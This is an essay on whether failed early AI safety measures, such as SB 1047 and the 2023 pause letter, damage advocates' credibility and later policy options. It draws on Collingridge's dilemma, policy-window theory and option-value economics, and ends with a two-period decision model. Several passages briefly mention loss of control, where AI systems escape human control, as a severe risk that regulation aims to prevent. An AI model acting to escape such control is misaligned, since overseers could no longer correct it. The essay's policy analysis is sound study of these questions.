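# Reputational and option costs of failed early AI safety interventions

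## What counts as a failed early attempt, and what it can cost

People who want protection against severe risks from artificial intelligence can agree about the danger and still disagree about when to act. Some favour laws, campaigns and public promises now, before serious harm occurs. Others fear that a measure that comes too soon and fails will discredit its backers, rouse opponents and spoil the chances of a better measure later. The reputational cost of a failed attempt is the damage to its backers' standing, and its option cost is the damage to later choices.

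Severe AI risks are harms that could reach a whole society or all of humanity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses several, including help for people trying to build biological weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

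Safety advocates are the people and organisations that press for measures against such risks, including campaigning groups, researchers such as Hinton, and some elected politicians. Some want to halt the most advanced AI development, while others want testing, reporting or a competent public agency, but a defeat for one group can hurt the rest.

An early attempt is a bill, campaign, public warning or commitment on AI risk that comes before the danger is widely visible or anyone knows the right remedy. Legislation is the most visible kind. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Public advocacy includes open letters, warnings and protests. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more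 powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Commitments are promises by companies or governments about their own conduct, such as the voluntary safety promises that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, as Lawfare reported.

A bill's failure is easy to identify because a veto happens on a specific date. A letter's failure is harder to identify because no such event marks it, and its signatories may have wanted different things from it, so anyone judging the letter must first decide what it was for. A commitment can weaken over years while its text stays on a website.

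### Four ways to fail

A bill that never passes is a simple case of failure. Its backers lose the measure and the effort they put into it, but it has no effects for anyone to blame on them.

A measure can also pass and later be reversed. Executive orders are especially vulnerable because one president can sign them and the next can withdraw them without a vote in Congress. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) counted the Biden administration's order on AI safety among the gains in danger, and with it the power and reach of the US AI Safety Institute. He thought advocates had failed to protect the order from partisan politics.

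Some measures stay in force but do no good, or do harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), predicted that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. The bill never took effect, so nobody could test his prediction. Governments did put technology assessment and environmental impact assessment into practice, so that decision-makers could weigh risks in advance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, concludes that these reviews rarely worked that way and instead turned to easier questions or became procedural formalities. Such failures are easy to miss because a law in force looks like a success from outside. It may also take the place of a better law.

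Another kind of failure is a warning that does not come true. According to Leicht, the prospect of AI-assisted work on pathogens appealed to advocates as a way to make the danger vivid to politicians, some of whom came to see it as more urgent than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that the models of the day posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had relied on the subject lost credibility. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with added safeguards, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A warning can therefore be right about a danger but wrong about when it will arrive, though its audience may not make that distinction.

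### What failure can cost

Reputational cost is the loss of belief, trust or access that a failed attempt brings on its backers or their cause. Option cost is the loss that an attempt causes in the number or quality of later choices. They often occur together, but Leicht's account includes an example of each without the other. The pathogen warnings made some advocates less believable but closed off no policy, since a legislature could still have adopted every measure previously open to it if someone else had made the case. With SB 1047, the cause kept its standing with Newsom, who rejected the bill but agreed in writing with its author that California could not wait for a catastrophe. However, the bill's critics had found one another, and Leicht expects them to reassemble quickly and fight the next such bill more effectively.

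Both examples rest on one policy specialist's reading of events, and he does not measure credibility or the opposition's strength. It is also unclear whether the failed attempts caused the later opposition. Companies that dislike regulation might have organised against the next bill anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened if advocates had never tried.

The definition of option cost should give more weight to the quality of the options lost than to their number. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, observed that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number left is practically infinite either way. People can still lose the options they would have wanted. Croy added that without reliable prediction they can identify those options only in retrospect, which makes an option cost hard to estimate even though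 it is easy to allege.

Several mechanisms could produce these costs. Counter-mobilisation occurs when opponents organise in response to an attempt. A false alarm effect occurs when people respond less to a warning because the event did not follow earlier warnings. Attitude inoculation occurs when people first hear a weak version of an argument along with a rebuttal, which makes them resistant to the argument later, so a clumsy campaign might make an audience resistant to a better one. Backlash is a measurable shift away from the position that a message or campaign supports, so a campaign that changes nobody's mind has failed without causing a backlash.

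A failed campaign may also leave a movement with more members, skill, allies or public support than it had before, which is called losing forward. Even a defeated proposal may widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming unreasonable. A movement's radicals can also raise or lower support for its moderates, through what is known as the radical flank effect.

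### Acting to learn

Learning value is what people learn from an attempt that improves later choices, and acting to learn means making an attempt partly to get that information. Advocates who draft a bill learn which definitions lawyers can challenge, which clauses companies will fight and which legislators will vote for it, and they could hardly learn all of this without trying.

The lesson from a failed attempt is more likely to justify the damage when people can easily undo the mistake. The British scholar David Collingridge called a decision highly corrigible when, as Croy explains, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon remove. A reporting rule that expires after two years would come close to this standard, but a permanent regulator with a badly drawn remit would not. In politics, one trial can also change the conditions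 of the next. An engineer who breaks a test part can make another, but a legislator who has sat through one weak case for AI regulation may be less receptive to the second, even if advocates have learned from the first.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge is better known for a problem he set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and he argued that this seldom happens. Early on, people can steer a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

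His example was the car. In 1908 designers could easily have changed how cars worked and how people used them, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, change had become very hard. Technologies become hard to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason, which is that people and firms acquire an interest in keeping a technology as it is.

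Collingridge thought control was still possible. He gave up on better forecasting and advised people to make decisions they could correct, choose systems they could control and keep their options open, which he regarded as three descriptions of the same thing. Genus and Stirling list further advice of his, including limits on entrenchment and less dogmatism among experts. He admitted that flexibility is expensive, but Croy argued that people may not be able to estimate the expense. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so a manufacturer who wanted the most correctable design could not have known which one that was or how much to pay for it. Croy also doubted that ignorance is often so complete. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those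 of the car.

Experience since 1980 partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies controlled many risks from new technologies, mainly because the harm ran through familiar channels such as known pollutants. Advocates of control often lost the first round or two and won later, as the harmful activity grew and the remedies became cheaper. That should encourage anyone who hopes to learn from early defeats, but late control counts as success only where the delay causes no irreversible harm. The article also places diffuse, weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest cases, and general-purpose AI seems to be one of them.

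Writers on AI still use Collingridge's dilemma. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, applies it to the question of when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, stress the danger of waiting and argue that too high a standard of evidence can lead to systematic neglect of some risks. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating now and to build the capacity to regulate competently later, which is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open.

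Collingridge's dilemma is about how well a rule fits a technology. It doesn't cover the political question of whether one failed rule makes the next harder to pass.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon asked in 1984 why only a few ideas reach the top of a government's agenda. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) summarise his answer as three separate streams. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one problem to another, sometimes after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists work slowly on solutions. In the politics stream, elections and shifts in the national mood give policymakers a motive to act, or take it away. A policy window is a limited period in which the streams meet and a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption, though most windows close before anyone can use them.

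*Policy Windows* reports that Kingdon compared a policy window to a launch window in space flight. A crew that misses the alignment has to wait for another. Advocates who miss a policy window also have to wait, but unlike mission planners, they cannot calculate when the next one will come.

Attention shifts faster than anyone can design a sound law, so the people who benefit from a policy window tend to be those who already have a proposal. Kingdon called them policy entrepreneurs. They prepare by circulating papers, giving testimony and pushing bills, and their proposals normally go through rounds of discussion, revision and renewed trial before one succeeds. Specialists soften a proposal until it looks technically workable, affordable, and acceptable to the public and to politicians. On this account, a failed bill can be a normal step toward a successful one, though the theory doesn't guarantee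 that success will follow.

Leicht applies the idea to AI, arguing that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened a window for safety policy and that advocates then tried to get more policy through than it allowed. How much that matters depends on how often windows open. If they open often, advocates lose little by spoiling one or by waiting for the next, but if they are rare, advocates have equally strong reasons to use the current one and to fear wasting it.

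Kingdon's followers have not settled how to recognise a window or predict one. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's framework, but counted only 334 as applying it. It also repeats an earlier review's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. A claim that a window is open or about to close is therefore mostly a judgement call. A window may also close before the evidence that Collingridge found missing in a technology's early years is available. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says that poor agenda management can result in windows closing before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

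### Timeline, March 2023 to October 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement.
- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- November 2023: Twenty-eight governments, including the United States and China, sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.
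- December 2023: European Union negotiators reach a provisional agreement on the AI Act.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- During 2025: Twelve companies publish or update documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.
- Autumn 2025: The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence.
- 24 March 2026: The Future of Life Institute's website lists a new joint statement, the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
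- October 2026: *Architecture Without an Architect* discusses Collingridge's dilemma in connection with the timing of AI governance.

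## The case for holding back and the replies to it

Most people who argue for holding back on AI rules think the danger is real. They disagree with other safety advocates about when to spend effort on it, and their reasons for waiting vary.

Leicht gives the fullest version of the case. In a 2024 essay, he looks back on almost two years in which advocates sought rules for dangers that did not yet exist, such as AI systems able to escape their users' control. He accepts that plenty of strong evidence supports these risks, but doubts it was a reason to legislate at the time. To justify strict rules in advance, advocates have to describe the danger vividly. They usually hedge carefully, but the hedges are usually lost in short meetings and press coverage, and people remember the dire scenario. If it does not happen, the false alarm could lead people to take even a more concrete and pressing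 warning less seriously later.

Such rules also give companies paperwork at once, while a law against a future danger makes nobody's life noticeably better in the near term. Advocates also need allies, and those allies have opponents of their own. When the European Union's AI Act seemed close to failing, advocates who mainly wanted its rules on general-purpose AI ended up defending the whole bill alongside a broad civil-society coalition. Leicht expects that association to be hard to undo. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, which made it easier for critics to portray the bill's backers as people protecting their own jobs from AI.

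Leicht would have put the effort into public institutions first. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, gained expertise and respect with little political backlash, because creating a new office provokes less resistance than imposing a new legal duty. Policymakers would then take the institutes' advice seriously at the next opportunity to make policy.

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might develop, worries that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the willingness to pause later and would give influence to the companies and countries that did not take part. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he supported the extinction statement but not the pause letter. He argued that a pause is worth most once AI is automating its own improvement, when six months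 instead of two to make a system safe could make an enormous difference. Political will should also be stronger then, he argued, because the evidence would be clear.

Leicht mostly worries about attempts that fail or achieve too little. Shulman mainly objects to a pause that takes effect too soon. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. He also welcomed the Biden administration's requirement that developers report on the training of powerful new models, because it let the government see what was coming without giving up the option to pause later.

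In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. He was less sure about campaigning for a pause, because a campaign might produce only a partial one. A government might ban large training runs, for example, but leave companies free to improve their algorithms and build more hardware. If the ban then collapsed, perhaps because people felt its supporters had "cried wolf", AI could advance much faster than if nobody had paused. Karnofsky thought a moratorium passed by the US legislature with broad public support would probably be good, but one based on executive orders that the next government was likely to overturn would be bad. He was not confident in either view. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

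In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) mainly want to protect innovation. They think lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They would leave most harms to the courts, which can apply established rules on negligence and defective products to new facts. Lawsuits could work for a car crash or a libel, where someone survives to sue and someone else can pay, but they would do little about a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier do allow for narrow, temporary statutes against truly novel systemic risks.

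### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument as a list, but their reasons fit together as follows:

1. Credibility with policymakers is limited, and failure uses it up.
2. An attempt organises opponents, who stay organised.
3. Early proposals are worse designed than later ones, because people know less.
4. A better moment will come.
5. Waiting keeps that moment usable.

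The conclusion is that advocates should put off ambitious measures and use the time to prepare.

All five premises are empirical, although evidence for some of them would be hard to collect. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement about how much worse it would be to act too late than too early. Someone who thinks a late response could mean extinction might find every premise plausible and still refuse to wait.

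An objection that would apply to a measure at any time is not a reason to delay it, though the two are easy to confuse. Shulman thought an early pause was probably a bad idea even apart from its political cost. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". According to a critical reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, part of his reasoning is that AI development is going better than it might have, with liberal democracies in control of the supply chain.

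### Credibility

Shulman treats political capital as limited, and he would put a six-month pause far down his list of requests to policymakers because it uses a lot of it for what it achieves. He would rather ask for intensive work on making AI systems safe, and for governments to gain the ability to stop companies from cutting corners disastrously in a race.

In *AI coordination needs clear wins*, Hubinger (2022) rejects the idea that people can save up influence and use it when it matters most. He points to research on American presidents showing that success in Congress leads to further success there and higher public approval. People who get things done gain a reputation for it, and others become more willing to work with them.

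But Hubinger adds that trying and failing has the opposite effect, so he recommends starting with small, clear wins. Like Leicht, he would have advocates choose fights they can win, but the two disagree about whether an advocate who does nothing keeps any influence.

The research on presidents may not apply to campaigners. A president can bargain with vetoes and appointments, but an advocacy group may have little to offer except a record of being right. Popular presidents probably also win more votes to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much one victory contributes to the next.

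Another reply is that advocates have little credibility to lose, because most politicians have never heard from them. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that most policymakers have not heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they see their task as persuasion, when they still need to inform people. He designed a campaign to do that informing for the advocacy group ControlAI, so he has a stake in the answer. His point is persuasive for legislators whom nobody has approached, since they cannot be tired of a warning they never heard, but less so for the few officials whom advocates brief repeatedly, and a bill's fate may depend on them.

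Researchers could test the premise that failure damages a group's reputation by asking legislators and their staff to rate advocacy groups before and after a bill fails, including similar groups that stayed out of the fight. If only the groups that backed the bill lost standing, that would be good evidence for the premise. The survey would have to include legislators who voted for the bill, because opponents may have distrusted its backers from the start.

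### Opponents

*GPT2 Five Years On* quotes at length from a June 2024 essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Clark thought that people who believed they were fighting for humanity's survival could not see how unpopular many of their ideas were, or how unreasonable those ideas sounded to anyone without the same intuitions. His examples included licences for AI developers and a worldwide shutdown of AI development. He asked advocates whether raising an army to save the future would also "create and equip an army from the present" to fight them.

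Leicht reports that SB 1047's critics largely kept opposing the bill even after its backers made substantial concessions. If that is right, advocates can't count on compromise to undo the organised opposition that an ambitious first draft provokes.

The usual reply is that companies with money at stake would organise anyway. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. But the EU was negotiating the AI Act that year, so the figure shows how well companies were represented once a law had been proposed, and is only weak evidence of what they would have done without one.

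The reply is also stronger for some opponents than for others. The largest AI developers can afford to watch any legislature that might regulate them. But Leicht's list of SB 1047's critics also includes academics sympathetic to open-source software and companies that are not market leaders. Many of these critics had no obvious reason to work together until there was a bill to oppose. An early attempt may therefore bring the biggest companies many new allies, even if it does little to mobilize the companies themselves.

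Lobbying records could help test the premise because they are dated. If AI companies' lobbying spending rose just as fast in states without an early safety bill as in states with one, the premise would look weak. A rise that began with a bill and continued for years after its defeat would support the premise. But companies may spend in advance where they expect regulation, so researchers would also need to examine spending before each bill.

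### Design

Dickinson and Frazier's main example of premature design is regulating models when the computation used to train them exceeds a threshold. SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both used this approach to pick out the most advanced models. Dickinson and Frazier say that many more models than lawmakers intended have passed the threshold or soon will, and they doubt that computation is a reliable guide to harm.

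They also argue that bad laws last because businesses adapt to them and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping them. A bad law in a large market can also affect other places. California's fire-safety rule for furniture fabric became a national standard in practice, and people understood only later that the flame-retardant chemicals harmed people's health.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) reports a similar problem with voluntary rules at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. He says that when the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. The percentage sounds more like an illustration than a measurement, but he says the company has run into the problem several times.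 Anthropic can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. He gives this experience as a reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

People who favour early attempts reply that a draft improves when others argue over it. Karnofsky makes a related point about responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies say in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards or a pause. When something is hard to design, his instinct is for someone to try it, learn from its shortcomings and try again. He also thought that at least someone should campaign for a pause, partly to find out how far the public could be mobilised.

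A failed bill can provide some of these lessons without binding anyone, so bad design is mainly a problem with early laws that pass. Lost credibility mainly follows attempts that fail. Critics of early action often mention both, but attributing the full harm of each to a single bill would be double counting.

Clark argues that policy is a ratchet: governments rarely give power back, so whatever power they receive today is the minimum they will have later. He offers this as a reason for caution and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent chilling effect on reactor construction. But someone who wants strong AI regulation could accept his description and draw the opposite conclusion, since a modest early law would then be a secure base for a better one. Executive orders are an exception to the ratchet, because a later president can revoke them.

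Lawmakers can also make an early statute easier to correct. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it, and sunrise clauses, which delay a law from taking effect until, for example, the responsible agency has the expertise to enforce it. They would also require a review of whether the law had reduced the harm it targeted. They doubt that American legislators will do much of this, because voters reward visible action more than careful experiment. That is a reason to expect badly designed laws at any time, including later, when advocates hope to do better.

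Parts of this premise are easy to check. Anyone can count how many models a threshold covers each year and compare that number with what the drafters expected. Comparing successive versions of a bill would help show whether the political fight removed its errors or just weakened it.

### Timing

Leicht expects that on many paths to seriously dangerous AI, medium-sized harms would come first and raise awareness without any campaign. Advocates could then point to tangible harms, and opponents would find it harder to make the issue partisan.

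Events in 2026 partly support him. Amodei recalls that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had focused on modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, because most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary technology. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then made the risks to banks and infrastructure hard to dismiss. Amodei now wants outside testing to be compulsory for the most powerful models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. He describes a "window of opportunity" in which policymakers are unusually open to acting.

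By Amodei's account, a better moment did arrive, along with a clearer idea of what to regulate. But he has an obvious interest in presenting his company's earlier caution as well judged. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also describes a brief window, which it credits to a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, but it says policymakers still worry about the wrong risks. Amodei also attributes the new openness partly to a public backlash against leaving AI unregulated, and people who had been warning the public since 2023 may have helped to produce that backlash, though it is unclear how much.

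Even if better moments to intervene come, it may be impossible to identify them in advance. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark makes a comparison with financial trading, where "the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent". A trader can be right about what will happen and still go broke by being wrong about when. Clark's essay looked back at OpenAI's 2019 decision not to release the full version of its language model GPT-2, for fear of misuse. Willison notes that five years after that decision, training a comparable model cost around $20.

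Clark concludes that advocates should avoid confident bets on a single forecast and support a few measures that would help in any future, such as government monitoring of what AI can do. The comparison weakens the case for waiting just as much. Advocates who plan to call for a pause when AI starts to automate AI research would have to recognise that point as it arrived and convince governments that they were right, possibly within months. Campaigners for an immediate pause add that people need time to get used to an idea before a crisis makes it useful.

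The danger might also arrive without warning. Leicht concedes that his argument assumes risk will increase fairly smoothly, with no sudden jump that would prevent a large warning shot (an alarming incident that society survives and can learn from). He acknowledges that some serious scholars reject this assumption and that his argument is less persuasive if they are right. He also says that advocates who thought the first policy window was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

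Assessing this premise requires evidence about AI as well as politics. The case for waiting is stronger if dangerous abilities appear gradually in tests and cause small harms before large ones. Claude Mythos Preview fits that pattern, since its hacking abilities became known before they had caused a disaster. But it is only one case, and other dangers may not follow the same pattern. Amodei himself warns that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders.

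### What waiting preserves

Waiting for a good moment helps only if there is time to act when it comes. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that Congress can take several years to pass a law and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. He worries that the policies now under discussion are at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic chose modest measures over binding rules, and the evidence and an opportunity to act did arrive, but he still thinks the response is late.

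Waiting may also leave other people to shape what politicians think. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht credits early advocates with influencing Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, through repeated meetings, and he traces the UK's AI safety institute and the first international AI safety summit to those meetings. The method worked because advocates reached people who were still forming their first impressions of AI, an opportunity that could not have been saved for later. Leicht thinks the method no longer works. But the institute and the summit are much closer to what he recommends than SB 1047 was.

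This version of holding back leaves plenty to do. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney also favours building institutions first, ones that can respond to new information so that mistakes remain fixable.

Another way to prepare is to agree now on what would justify a pause later. Karnofsky thought this could attract people who considered the danger remote, because they would give up little if they were right. The journalist Ezra Klein made a similar political judgement. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that promising to slow companies down was not a winning position, but he thought advocates could win a fight over what companies must achieve before releasing a product.

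A conditional rule of this kind reduces the problem of timing, because the pause would begin when test results triggered it. It also doesn't require anyone to stop work already under way. However, it is harder to explain than an immediate pause, and companies may look for ways around the test. Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might treat the companies' own policies as sufficient and put off regulation, but he judged that risk fairly low and worth taking.

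The premise that waiting keeps options open is probably the hardest of the five to check, because historians will seldom find the bills that advocates decided not to write. Studies of past campaigns are therefore likely to show more about the harm from failed attempts than about the harm from waiting.

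## Formal models of acting now or waiting

Economists began to put a value on waiting in the 1970s, when they studied irreversible decisions. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar result for land that people could develop now or later.

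People who clear an old forest cannot get it back, so if they expect to learn more about what it is worth, there is extra value in leaving it standing for now and keeping the choice to clear it later. Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as its three conditions. If delay brings no information, this value disappears.

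### The value of waiting

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of a project that costs 1 and pays either 2 or 0, with equal probability. Starting it today yields an average profit of zero. Someone who waits to find out the payoff will go ahead only if it is 2. Their average profit is 0.5, less a discount for the delay, and all of it comes from learning the payoff before deciding.

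The same reasoning works for any two uncertain outcomes, A and B, where E means the average:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

The left side of the inequality is the average result for someone who learns the outcomes and then picks the better one, and the right side is the result for someone who has to pick in advance. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses this inequality to show that quasi-option value is never negative.

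Waiting isn't always best, though. If the good payoff in Traeger's example is 4 instead of 2, starting today is worth 1 on average, and waiting is worth 1.5 before discounting. Waiting is then better only if a gain in the next period is worth more than two-thirds of the same gain now. If it is worth 90% as much, waiting yields 1.35. Of that 1.35, the project would earn 0.9 by starting later with no new information, and the other 0.45 is the quasi-option value.

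Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a version for business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared a factory that a firm has not yet built to a financial option, which is a right to buy a share later at a set price. A firm that builds now gives up the right to wait, so it should count the value of that right as part of the factory's cost. Traeger explains that this value differs from quasi-option value, though Fisher thought they were the same. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning for someone who waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from being able to wait at all. In the example above, the first is 0.45 and the second is 0.35. Both lead to the same decision when used correctly.

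Few people have tried to measure quasi-option value, and the results vary. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of the average amount people would pay.

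### When waiting is irreversible too

The theory gives reasons both to delay AI rules and to adopt them early. Waiting allows more evidence about AI to arrive before companies spend money they cannot recover on complying with a bad law, but the harm that a law is meant to prevent may also be permanent. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, writes that these two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions".

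Pindyck gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and ends emissions of a pollutant. In ten years, society will learn whether the pollutant does $10 or $30 of harm per ton each year, with both equally likely. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting the policy today, with a net gain of $0.5 billion. Once Pindyck allows for the option to delay, waiting is better by $87 million. But if the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million.

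In Pindyck's model, more uncertainty favours waiting. With the original rate of breakdown, and possible harms of $0 and $40, waiting is better by $506 million, because society would have more to regret if it paid for the policy and the pollutant turned out to be harmless. However, Pindyck keeps the average harm the same when he widens the range. If people become less certain about AI because the worst outcomes now look worse, their estimate of the average harm also rises, so this result doesn't give them a reason to wait.

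Waiting can be best even when the damage is permanent. In a fuller version of the model, the pollutant never breaks down and society can act at any moment. In Pindyck's main case, it is still best to wait until the benefits of the policy are more than twice its cost. But the model also assumes that pollution builds up gradually and that society never loses the ability to stop it, and both assumptions may be false for AI.

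Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models catastrophe as a sudden, irreversible loss of human control over AI. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying development so long that a rival catches up, and has to write the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. The research may achieve more later, when better models are available, but a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap. In Gan's numerical scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the laboratory does safety research first and then develops its models at the usual pace, the risk falls to 8%, provided the research reaches a minimum productivity, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages illustrate the trade-off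 but are poor evidence of its actual size.

The theory of waiting also assumes that information arrives over time whether or not anyone acts, which fits politics badly. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out this assumption in Arrow and Fisher's model, where the action is developing land. Some information about AI does arrive this way, for example when a new model shows an unexpected ability. But advocates are unlikely to find out which legislators will vote for a bill unless somebody introduces one.

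*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, treats a small trial as a third choice besides waiting and committing fully. A company that waits keeps its flexibility but builds no capability, whereas a pilot project costs a limited amount and teaches it something. A narrow reporting bill might do the same for safety advocates. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a real option requires a credible right to act later. A company that owns a site can usually build on it next year, but advocates have no comparable right to a vote in a future legislature.

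### A two-period model

A simple model can combine the danger of failing early with the danger of waiting too long. It has six quantities:

- p1 is the chance that an early attempt succeeds, and V1 is the value of that success.
- p2 is the chance that a later attempt succeeds if nobody tried earlier, and V2 is the value of that success.
- h is the chance that no later attempt is possible, perhaps because a catastrophe has happened or no policy window opens.
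- d is the change in p2 after an early attempt fails. It is negative if the failure does damage, and positive if it builds capacity or teaches useful lessons.

The case for holding back assumes that d is negative, V1 is less than V2, p2 is greater than p1 and h is small.

The expected value of waiting is (1 − h)·p2·V2. An early attempt has a chance p1 of producing V1, and if it fails there may still be a second attempt, with its chance of success changed by d. Trying early is therefore better when:

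p1·V1 + (1 − p1)(1 − h)(p2 + d)·V2 > (1 − h)·p2·V2

Subtracting the right side from the left and collecting terms gives:

p1[V1 − (1 − h)·p2·V2] + (1 − p1)(1 − h)·V2·d > 0

The first term is the advantage of an early success over waiting, multiplied by the chance of getting it. The second is the effect of an early failure on the later attempt. They cancel out at the break-even value of d:

d = −p1[V1 − (1 − h)·p2·V2] / [(1 − p1)(1 − h)·V2]

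If the true d is higher than this, trying early is the better choice.

Suppose an early attempt has a 20% chance of success, a later one has a 50% chance, there is a 20% chance that no later attempt is possible, and success is worth 1 in either case. The break-even d is then about −0.19, so waiting is better only if an early failure would cut the later chance of success from 50% to below about 31%. The table changes one number at a time. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

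| Case | Value of waiting | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|
| p1 = 0.2, p2 = 0.5, h = 0.2, V1 = V2 = 1 | 0.40 | −0.19 |
| Later attempt less likely to be possible: h = 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.38 |
| Early success worth half as much: V1 = 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Early attempt is a long shot: p1 = 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Later attempt more promising: p2 = 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.11 |

When h rises to 0.5, advocates can accept twice as much damage. Waiting is worth less, and damage to a second attempt matters less because there may not be one. Two people who agree that a failed bill would lower the later chance of success by 25 percentage points can therefore disagree about whether to introduce it, since doing so would be a mistake if h is 0.2 but worthwhile if h is 0.5.

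The value of h also depends on how long advocates plan to wait. If they face a constant 1% risk each month of permanently losing the opportunity, h reaches 0.2 after about 22 months and 0.5 after almost six years. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon would use a higher monthly risk, which shortens both periods.

Halving the value of an early success to 0.5 makes it only slightly better than waiting, which is worth 0.4, so even a little damage from failure cancels the advantage. If V1 fell below 0.4, an early success would be worse than waiting, and an early attempt would make sense only if its failure improved the later chances. Advocates who debate the damage from losing therefore also need to ask how good the measure would be if it passed.

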